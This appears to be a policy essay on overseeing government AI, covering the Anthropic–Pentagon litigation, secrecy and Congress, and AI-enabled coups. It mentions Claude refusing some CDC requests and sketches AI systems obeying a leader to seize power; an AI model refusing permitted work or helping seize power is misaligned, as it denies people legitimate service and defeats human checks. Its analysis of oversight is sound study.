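On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). That law has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person", adversary or not, might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military did with it, even if the company had no access afterwards. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but thought this made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that FASCSA also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

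The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because they read the same events differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The appeals court apparently treated the same refusals as a sign that Claude might fail in a war. It also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

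The appeals court's view of the motive has some merit. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the government acted only when Anthropic turned down a contract term. But the company had worked under the same two restrictions since 2024, and nobody at the Pentagon seems to have mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. The memo lists hostility in the press among its reasons, so it is hard to conclude that the press had nothing to do with the decision.

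After both rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as reported by Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail. This one may have a better chance because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*.

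### How much the courts protected

The case moved quickly by court standards. Anthropic got a temporary order 27 days after Trump's post and a final ruling from Lin after six months, but the case is still open after nine. A company with many other customers can survive that long, but a smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given in during the first week.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have preserved the two restrictions. Lin protected the company from punishment for insisting on them but said repeatedly that the Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere. Hegseth had already pointed out that other suppliers did not object. The litigation therefore did almost nothing to limit how the military uses AI. Whether it may use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale still depends on general surveillance laws and how the executive branch's lawyers interpret them.

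Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". His argument deserves attention because it is close to the argument for putting a democracy in charge of the leading AI project, and few people would want a software company to approve individual military operations. Michael accused Anthropic of seeking that role because the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its two limits. Allowing "any lawful use" also does not directly give the American people the decision, because the executive decides wherever Congress has made no specific rule.

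The dispute also depended on Anthropic being a separate company. It had its own money and lawyers, and its executives could criticise the defense secretary without losing their jobs. Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic had been a government laboratory, its director could have objected in private or resigned, but would probably have had no case to bring. A government that owned the leading project would therefore face one fewer check than the Trump administration did in 2026.

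The appeals court's reading of FASCSA could weaken the check even for private companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors, asks whether a company would now count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send logistics staff into a war zone without protection, or threatened to cut off a cloud customer for not paying. These examples may be far-fetched, and the firm's clients have an interest in a narrow reading. But an AI developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon would now take a real risk by setting its own conditions.

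Anthropic also had some leverage, because a government can punish a leading developer and still need its best model, at least while no other supplier has one as good. In April, while the Pentagon still officially regarded Anthropic as a security threat, the company briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around the same time.

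### Early access, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government's other measures of 2026 rely on cooperation. Trump's June order created the voluntary scheme for 30 days' early access to new models. How free developers feel to refuse may depend on the Anthropic case. If a developer refuses to show the government a model that it also hopes to sell to the Pentagon, the defense secretary might argue, under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, that a model nobody in government has examined is a supply chain risk. No official is known to have made that threat, but a company's lawyers could advise cooperation without it.

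On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It commits each company to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but NDTV Profit reports that it is not legally enforceable (*'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). An auditor might find problems that a company has missed or preferred not to look for, but the company would mostly decide whether to act on them, because the accord gives officials no power to stop a training run or delay a release.

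On 4 October, Trump announced a body to coordinate the government's own AI work. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence", and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its task is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others.

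The task force's members already have considerable powers in their own jobs, although the president's announcement gave the group no new legal powers. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court over unfair competition or deceiving consumers, and Michael helps decide what AI the Pentagon buys. Putting them in one group that answers to the White House makes it easier to use those powers together. This could make policy more coherent, since in April one part of the government was courting Anthropic while another was trying to exclude it. It could also make it easier to put pressure on a company that has annoyed the president. Michael's presence will not reassure Anthropic, because he wrote the memo against it.

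### Proposals to own part of the companies

Ownership would give the government a different kind of influence. Senator Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, and OpenAI has reportedly suggested 5% government stakes. Both would give the public a share of the profits from a technology that may make a few companies extremely rich.

Sanders's bill would be challenged in court immediately. The US constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and shareholders would surely argue that a tax on half a company is direct, or that it is a seizure without compensation. Investors might also put less money into AI companies if they expected the government to take half of the next successful one too. Sanders's supporters could reply that a one-time tax leaves future profits alone, but a government that had imposed it once would find it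 hard to convince investors that it would never do so again.

A more serious objection is that a president could use the fund to pressure a company from within. In February, Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions and could only threaten it from outside. If a public fund had held half of Anthropic's votes, and the fund's managers had answered to the president, they could have pushed the board to change the terms. Anthropic would have had no designation to challenge, and there might have been no public argument. An independent fund would be safer, for example one whose members served long terms and were hard to dismiss. But the government would then have less of the control that the bill is meant to provide.

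The 5% stake is too small to direct a company but large enough to give the government a reason to care about the share price. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion. If an official then orders a six-month delay for safety reasons and the developer's value falls by a fifth, the public fund loses $10 billion. With a 50% stake the loss would be ten times as large, but a government with half the votes could at least order the delay itself. OpenAI could also gain from the smaller offer, since a government that owns part of every large AI company may be less inclined to break one up or tax it heavily.

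### What Congress has voted on

Congress passed the laws behind some of the AI measures described above but has not voted on any of the measures themselves, which affects how easily they can be undone.

| Measure | Legal basis | Vote in Congress | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to all agencies to drop Anthropic | The president's authority over federal agencies | None | The president; Lin has blocked its enforcement |
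| Defense Production Act (threatened only) | Law of 1950 | On the law, not on its use here | The president, the courts, or Congress by changing the law |
| First designation of Anthropic | Section 3252, on defence procurement | On the law; committees received a notice | The defense secretary; Lin has struck it down |
| Second designation of Anthropic | FASCSA, 2018 | On the law, not on the designation | The defense secretary, the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court, or Congress by changing the law |
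| Early access to new models | Presidential order and the companies' consent | None | The president; a company can also decline |
| White House accord | The companies' promises | None | Any company, for itself |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | None | The president |
| 5% stakes (proposed) | Probably agreements with the companies | None so far | The government could sell, unless the agreements forbid it |
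| 50% stakes (proposed) | A new tax law | Would need one | Congress by a new law, or the courts |

A new president could end most of the measures already in force on their first day. That may reassure people who fear these measures, but it also means they can't be relied on for lasting protection from dangerous AI. A president can also do a great deal under old laws. Congress passed Section 3252 out of concern about foreign attacks on military computers, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2026, Hegseth applied the law to an American company based in San Francisco.

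Congress can investigate even where it has not legislated, and the Democrats, who won control in November, will be able to do so from January. They may find it harder to get answers from companies that work for the government. Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to a short item in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. Companies may also be careful about what they volunteer after seeing what happened to Anthropic this year.

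Congress could write rules for the government's own use of AI, but it would struggle to foresee every situation. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress instead approve individual systems, much as the Senate approves senior officials. Congress would first ban the use of advanced AI in a few areas where the government could easily abuse it, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The president could then request an exception by describing the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress could grant the exception by passing an ordinary law. Officials who used a system without approval could face prosecution, and so could companies that knowingly helped them.

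O'Keefe's ban would have moved half of Anthropic's dispute from a contract negotiation to Congress. Mass surveillance of Americans would need a vote, but autonomous weapons used abroad are not among his examples. He admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and he wants it to have its own office of AI experts. When Congress cannot agree on a rule now, the executive can usually go ahead, whereas under the ban it would have to wait. But Congress would first have to pass the ban, and the president could veto it.

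## Can legislatures, courts and the public oversee a secret AI project?

Congress can approve or refuse an AI system only if it knows the system exists. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was largely public, but a government laboratory would probably do much of its work in secret. Its systems could break into foreign networks, and rival states would want to steal them. Overseers would then depend on the project's own officials for most of their information.

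### How classification keeps overseers out

American officials classify information according to the damage its release could do to national security. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a "need to know", which the agency holding the information largely decides. For its most sensitive work, an agency can set up a special access programme with a separate list of approved readers. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a law review article on the structure of government secrets, reports about 23.4 million acts of classification in the 2008 fiscal year, a record at the time.

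Members of Congress do not need clearances, but they see only what the executive shows them. Agencies must normally keep both chambers' intelligence committees informed. Covert actions are operations abroad that the United States intends to deny, and for the most sensitive of these the president can limit notice to eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee. The defense secretary can skip the usual report on a special access programme and tell only the senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees. A Pentagon AI laboratory would more likely come under the special access rule, since training a model is not in itself a covert action.

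Such a briefing can give a legislator little power to oversee a programme. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the eight, was told that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting some Americans' international calls without warrants. He could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, saying that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme, and he put a copy of the letter in a safe. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than two years later. The test results of a new AI model are harder to understand than a wiretap, and a senator who heard them under the same rules would need an expert even to know which questions to ask.

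Members of Congress can reveal secrets in Congress without being prosecuted, because the constitution protects what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. Few have followed him, partly because a member who reveals secrets can expect to lose access to them.

Courts face a different obstacle, the state secrets privilege, which lets the executive withhold evidence from a lawsuit. When someone suing the government asks for a document, the head of the department that holds it can sign a statement that releasing it would endanger national security. If the judge finds that claim reasonable, sometimes without reading the document, the document stays out of the case. If the plaintiff cannot prove the claim without it, or the government cannot defend itself without it, the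 judge dismisses the case.

The Supreme Court established the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of a B-29 bomber, and their widows asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and the justices upheld the refusal without looking at the report. The families obtained it about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. Murphy (2025), in *Chamber of Secrets*, accuses the Court of going along with the executive's decisions and supports the State Secrets Protection Act, a bill that would make judges examine the evidence. Congress has considered the bill but never passed it. A 2022 ruling let the government block testimony about the CIA's treatment of a detainee, Abu Zubaydah, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law fears that the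 government can now use the privilege to cover up illegal conduct.

Many cases fail even earlier. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance from Amnesty International and others because they could not show that the agency was likely to intercept their messages. Anthropic did not have this problem in 2026 because Hegseth had announced its punishment on social media. A person placed on a watchlist by a secret AI system would have to show that the system existed and that it had selected her.

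The press and the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified ones. So reporters depend on officials who are willing to talk, and those officials risk prison under the Espionage Act of 1917. Courts have not allowed defendants to argue that the public had good reason to know. People still talk, as the press reports about the NSA and Mythos suggest. But the public learns from a leak only what one official knew and chose to reveal, which may be far from the most important thing the project is doing.

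### Secrets that nobody knows to look for

An overseer who knows that officials are hiding something is in a much better position than one who suspects nothing. Pozen calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that something is being hidden and deep if they don't, adapting a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. Citizens can sue for photographs of detainee abuse, campaign about them or vote against the government that hides them, but only if they know that the photographs exist. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people find it hard to request records they do not know exist.

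Most government secrets fall in between, and Pozen judges their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know, and when they find out. He imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister that only the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House know about. These officials have similar training and loyalties, so none is likely to object. If a few Justice Department lawyers also learn of the plot, they will probably try to stop it, because assassination is illegal and enforcing the law is their job. The public still knows nothing, but the secret is shallower and the plot less likely to go ahead. Pozen accepts many of the usual arguments for keeping secrets but finds deep ones much harder to justify.

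A national AI project could hardly be a deep secret as a whole, because it would need very large data centres and dozens of well-known researchers would stop publishing at about the same time. But Pozen warns that almost any secret looks shallow if described generally enough. Everyone might know that the government was building advanced AI, while nobody outside the project knew that it had trained a model to predict which citizens would organise protests. A government could make its secrets shallower by publishing the number of models it had trained and their broad purposes, without revealing how they worked, so that legislators would at least know what to ask about.

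### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it

Most of Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. In a December 1942 report to senior officials, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw American wartime research, asked Roosevelt to request at least $315 million from Congress early the next year (Bush, 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). Roosevelt approved the project's expansion on 28 December, according to Atomic Archive. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, later explained that the money came from the Army Corps of Engineers and a War Department fund called "Expediting Production". He described a constant struggle to get money from Congress while keeping the project secret (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*).

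By 1944 the project needed more money than officials could quietly divert. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, told the leaders of the House about the bomb. In June, Stimson and Bush told a few senators. One was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says seven or eight of the 531 lawmakers knew. Those who knew hid $800 million in that year's military spending bill under the words "expediting production". Stimson and his colleagues had also asked them to discourage debate. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had questioned the item.

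Other members could tell that something was going on. The project employed about 120,000 people, many of them members' constituents, and stories of waste and expensive housing had reached Washington. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money into the fund. He told its members that the project was vital to the war and had already cost $1.2 billion. They raised no objection, although he refused to answer several other questions.

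Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who liked to inspect military sites at his own expense, was harder to satisfy. Patterson had already talked him out of one visit. When Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more, Patterson met him and two colleagues on 24 February and told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Afterwards Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would be enough for the time being. Stimson also asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, how to keep a congressman, probably Engel, away from the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee (Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*).

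Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with several other congressmen, after Truman became president. The bomb had been a shallow secret for him, because he knew that officials were withholding something and so had a reason to keep asking. It was a deep secret for most of his colleagues, who did not know that anything was being withheld. Yet even Engel could only ask whether the army was spending too much on roads, not whether the country should build an atomic bomb or what it should do with one.

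Truman himself had come close to finding out. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in defence spending, and in June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on condition that Stimson take full responsibility (Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*). A letter Truman wrote that July suggests he had heard something about a powerful secret weapon, but the Department of Energy's historians say he did not know of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, almost three months after Truman became vice president. Roosevelt had not included Truman, even though a vice president could be told about the project. Bush had addressed his 1942 report to Truman's predecessor, Henry Wallace.

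Soon after Truman took office, Stimson mentioned the project to him but did not press the matter. On 24 April Stimson wrote that he ought to explain it "without much further delay" (Stimson (1945), in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*), and the next day he and Groves gave Truman a full briefing. Two days before the briefing, Groves wrote that the bomb should be a decisive factor in winning the war and that America would be much safer if it kept its lead (Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Truman learned about the project from the two men most committed to it, less than 15 weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. He had little time to consult other advisers, though he might have made the same decisions if he had.

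Secrecy let the project make decisions quickly and, in Atomic Archive's words, "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations", and Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him. Leaders of both parties in Congress had agreed to the secrecy, so it had more consent than if the executive branch had acted alone. But the political considerations it removed included objections from members of Congress to a site in their district or to the whole idea. Even afterwards, Congress did not have a full record of its own part. Elmer Thomas, one of the senators who knew, had to ask Groves for help with a history of how Congress had funded the bomb, according to the archive's summary of Thomas (1944), *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development*.

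Congress might not do much better now. Edmondson thinks senior members of the security committees usually keep what they hear to themselves, and some CIA activities still do not appear in the published budget. A government running an AI project in peacetime could not cite a world war to justify secrecy, but it might make a similar case if it believed it was in a race with China.

### What intelligence oversight caught and what it missed

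American intelligence agencies worked for decades with even less supervision than Groves had. That changed after December 1974, when the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up the Church Committee to investigate. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and had opened more than 200,000 letters. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. For 30 years the NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from the companies that carried them. This went on under presidents of both parties, and several elections didn't stop it because voters didn't know about it.

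Congress then created a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve spying on people in the United States for foreign intelligence. For the first time, people outside the agencies had a regular right to know what the agencies were doing. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) is mostly pessimistic about checks on presidents, but he credits the Church Committee reforms with "real constraints on executive surveillance".

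In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, including who had called whom and for how long. The FISA court had approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it. But the court normally heard only the government's side and kept its reading of the law secret. In 2009 one of its judges found that the NSA had been breaking the court's conditions since 2006, which he learned only because the government reported the violations.

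Legislators who disliked the programme could do little with what they knew. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but he could not explain why. Congress renewed the law that year, although the House intelligence committee had not given other House members a letter explaining the programme. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but felt unable to say so.

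After the leak, the other checks began to work. The documents included a court order to a Verizon subsidiary. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that subsidiary, so it could show that the NSA had collected its records. Amnesty had lacked that kind of proof a few months earlier. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme, and the following month Congress voted to end it in its existing form. Both the court and Congress had been capable of stopping the programme but did nothing for years, mainly because the people who knew about it could not tell those who might object.

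The reforms of the 1970s still deserve some credit. The FBI had tried to suppress dissent in the 1960s, but a review panel that President Barack Obama appointed after the leak found no official effort to do so. The committees and the court may well have discouraged officials from trying again. They worked less well against a programme that the executive, the court and senior legislators had all come to regard as normal.

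### AI inside a secret agency

AI could make secret decisions hard to understand even for people with full access to them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this the "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The first box is national security secrecy, which already keeps most outsiders from seeing what the executive does. The second is the AI system itself, because users and even its programmers usually cannot tell why it reached a particular conclusion.

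The Defense Department already uses AI to search drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. If the system marks a wedding party as fighters and an officer orders a strike, classification may prevent the public from learning that AI played any part. A committee that obtains the whole file can ask the officer why he trusted the system, but he may not know why it identified the guests as fighters. It will also be hard to decide who was at fault. In a March 2026 talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks also imagined American and foreign cyber tools clashing and escalating into a full conflict "almost accidentally".

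Secrecy is probably a worse problem for oversight than the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. People cannot fully explain their decisions either, and an investigator cannot show an officer 10,000 invented scenes to see how often he mistakes a wedding for a militia. She can run that test on an AI system if the agency gives her access. Rozenshtein thinks the two problems together make the usual checks ineffective, partly because Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive. But a committee with the right to test the system could learn a lot about its errors without understanding how it works inside.

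Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, and require regular reports. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, since its oversight is now limited by thin staffing and a lack of expertise. She would also rely on less familiar overseers, including allied governments and technology companies, which often see part of an agency's work because it needs their help. Companies' ability to oversee agencies is already limited. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data.

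Automation could also remove the people who expose wrongdoing. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list scandals that insiders made public, from the My Lai massacre in Vietnam to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They argue that government AI systems will not report wrongdoing by default, because engineers will have to build them to protect secrets. Officials who know this may give AI their most controversial work.

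The effect could be large even if some people remain. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using a Pentagon system for analysing video can now do work that once took 2,000. If each employee who knows of an abuse has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 86% with 2,000 such employees and about 2% with 20. A president who wanted to hide an abuse would therefore prefer the smaller staff, though the real figures would depend on the abuse and on who the 20 were.

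O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could instead build systems that report wrongdoing to Congress or send updates to particular committees. This would be difficult. A system that handled ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in every 10,000 would send Congress 1,000 false reports a day. Foreign spies might also trick it into sending secrets to the wrong place, and few agencies would want to buy a system that could report them.

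Keeping records may be more practical. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much more auditable than people, because they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. The lawmakers who hid the money for the atomic bomb kept almost no written record of their meetings. An official who told an AI system to hide such funding would leave a written instruction, unless someone had turned off the logging. Forethought proposes that Congress require full logs, give them the legal status of federal records, and have suspicious entries sent automatically to a body such as a congressional committee. It also proposes strengthening the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and letting security whistleblowers talk to Congress more freely.

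These are proposals, and Forethought says the tools still need trials before agencies can use them on classified work. The logs would help only if the agency could not edit them and someone outside it could read them. A system's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. Even so, Wyden's colleagues would have learned more from an accurate log of who asked for what than they did from Clapper.

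### What secrecy protects

A government has good reasons to keep some things secret. The most valuable part of a trained AI model is its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a thief who copies them gets the results of an enormous investment without paying for it. A new training method is even easier to leak, because a researcher can explain it in a few sentences. A list of undiscovered flaws in foreign software loses its value as soon as the software's owners see it. Each additional person who knows such things adds some risk of a leak.

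However, legislators can oversee a project without having the model weights. They need to know which models exist, what the test results were, what the government is using the models for and who gave the orders. A committee could receive all of this without being able to build a model. The government hid the atomic bomb project from most of Congress, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it, most famously Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Stalin knew about the project while Senator Truman was still asking Stimson about the project's land in Washington State. This is only one case, and tighter controls on scientists may have stopped other spies, but it gives little support to the idea that informing a few more legislators would have been the main danger.

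The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that oversight can make a democracy stronger abroad. Leaders need secrecy to surprise an enemy, but voters fear that they will also use it to hide incompetence or corruption. Colaresi proposes letting leaders keep secrets for a time while giving legislatures, courts and the press the means to reveal those secrets later. Leaders who expect eventual disclosure have a reason not to abuse secrecy, and voters who know this can support policies they cannot yet see. When he compared democracies, he found that those with stronger oversight had more public support for military spending and did better in international disputes. This is evidence against the common claim that oversight must weaken a country, but it does not prove that oversight caused the better results, because countries with good oversight may differ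 in other ways that also help them.

The harm from delaying disclosure also depends on what is being kept secret. The prospect of disclosure in ten years may discourage a minister from taking bribes, but it will do much less to discourage a president who expects to have left office by then, or who is about to release an AI system that nobody can withdraw.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that legislators and judges cannot easily tell whether the executive is hiding something for a good reason, because they depend on it for the facts. He concludes that unauthorised disclosure may be the best check available, though he is uneasy about it because leakers have motives of their own and newspaper editors are unelected. He thinks a leak is justified only if it reveals serious wrongdoing on good evidence, does not do disproportionate harm to public safety,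 and discloses no more than necessary. He also thinks leakers should identify themselves so that others can judge their motives.

Sagar reasons mainly from American law and history and does not measure how often leaks do more good than harm. Past American scandals support his main point, since unauthorised disclosures led to both the Church Committee and the end of the telephone programme. Snowden's case also shows why limits on leaking are hard to enforce. He gave his name, and a court later found the telephone programme unlawful, but he also took very many files about foreign intelligence that were unrelated to Americans' privacy. An AI researcher with the same convictions could take a model's weights.

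## Could a head of government use the project to seize power?

Overseers who find out what a secret project is doing still need a way to stop it. The strongest sanction in a democracy is to remove the leader through an election, impeachment or criminal trial. Removal works because soldiers, police and civil servants stop taking orders from someone who has lost the right to give them. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegally seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. If AI systems replaced those soldiers and officials and kept obeying the leader, a court could rule against the leader and have nobody to enforce the ruling.

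### Why coups in established democracies usually fail

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, distinguishes sudden coups, in which officers use troops to overthrow a government, from slower ones, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power. To explain why established democracies have been fairly safe from sudden coups, he draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another or kill civilians, so when a coup begins, most of them want to end up on the winning side. A small part of an army can therefore win if everyone else believes it has already won. In a country like the United States, the same reasoning protects the government, because an officer considering a plot expects nearly all the others to stay loyal to the constitution, and expects to go to prison if he joins.

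A leader also has a better chance of seizing power if the plot needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100 officers and officials, each with a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is about 0.6%. If the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people watch each other before they decide, and a plot can succeed despite a few refusals.

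Coup leaders still need other people's cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's president, spent 2024 fighting an opposition that controlled the National Assembly. In March he reportedly told his defence minister and his intelligence chief that he intended to declare martial law, and both objected. By September he had moved the defence minister to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since school. Opposition politicians said publicly that Yoon was planning martial law, but his office called the claim groundless.

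On the evening of 3 December, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The meeting lasted about five minutes. At 22:27 he declared martial law on television, and his decree banned political activity, including sessions of the Assembly. Three minutes later Kim spoke to the army's senior commanders by video and threatened to punish anyone who disobeyed. At 22:53 Yoon phoned the deputy director of the National Intelligence Service and told him to help arrest his opponents. The list of targets included the leader of Yoon's own party. The deputy director said he refused.

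Police blocked the entrance to the Assembly, and some members climbed over the walls to get in (The Korea Times, 2025). The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, asked citizens in a live internet broadcast to come to the building, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*.

Soldiers tried the back door at 00:12 and broke in through the windows at 00:36, while parliamentary staff and citizens barricaded the way to the chamber. The session opened at 00:48. At 00:50 Yoon and Kim ordered two commanders to break into the chamber and drag the members out. Nobody had carried out that order by 01:02, when all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The troops began to leave at 01:11. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at 04:26, about six hours after his broadcast.

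The members had time to vote largely because the soldiers were slow. The troops hesitated when angry citizens blocked them with bare hands, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. Yoon had also sent units to the election commission, which he suspected of fraud. Some of these soldiers drove slowly or pulled in at rest stops. One legislator said others stopped to eat noodles at a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers played a crucial part in stopping Yoon.

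When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, soldiers and police carried out illegal orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. Special forces still broke into the parliament, and the Constitutional Court later removed the national police chief for trying to keep lawmakers out of the chamber, as Newsday (2025) reported. *Testing Democratic Resilience* adds that the Assembly had passed a similar resolution to end martial law in 1952, and the president ignored it. The Assembly's legal power was much the same both times, but in 2024 the soldiers and police respected it.

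Removing Yoon took longer. Impeachment needed 200 of the Assembly's 300 votes, and the first motion failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away. A second passed a week later with 204 votes after 12 members of his party changed sides, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*. Yoon told the Constitutional Court that the decree had only been a warning to the opposition, and that it had ended too soon to do any harm. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, by the judge Eungi Hong, describes how the court rejected both arguments and held that martial law requires an actual crisis beyond the power of the police. The court upheld the impeachment by eight votes to none on 4 April 2025, 111 days after the Assembly's vote. The presidential office lowered its flag twenty minutes later,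 according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

Yoon's guards had been less cooperative when investigators came to arrest him on 3 January. The Presidential Security Service blocked the investigators with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. They succeeded only on their second attempt, 12 days later. A few hundred loyal people had delayed the arrest of a president whom the Assembly had already suspended.

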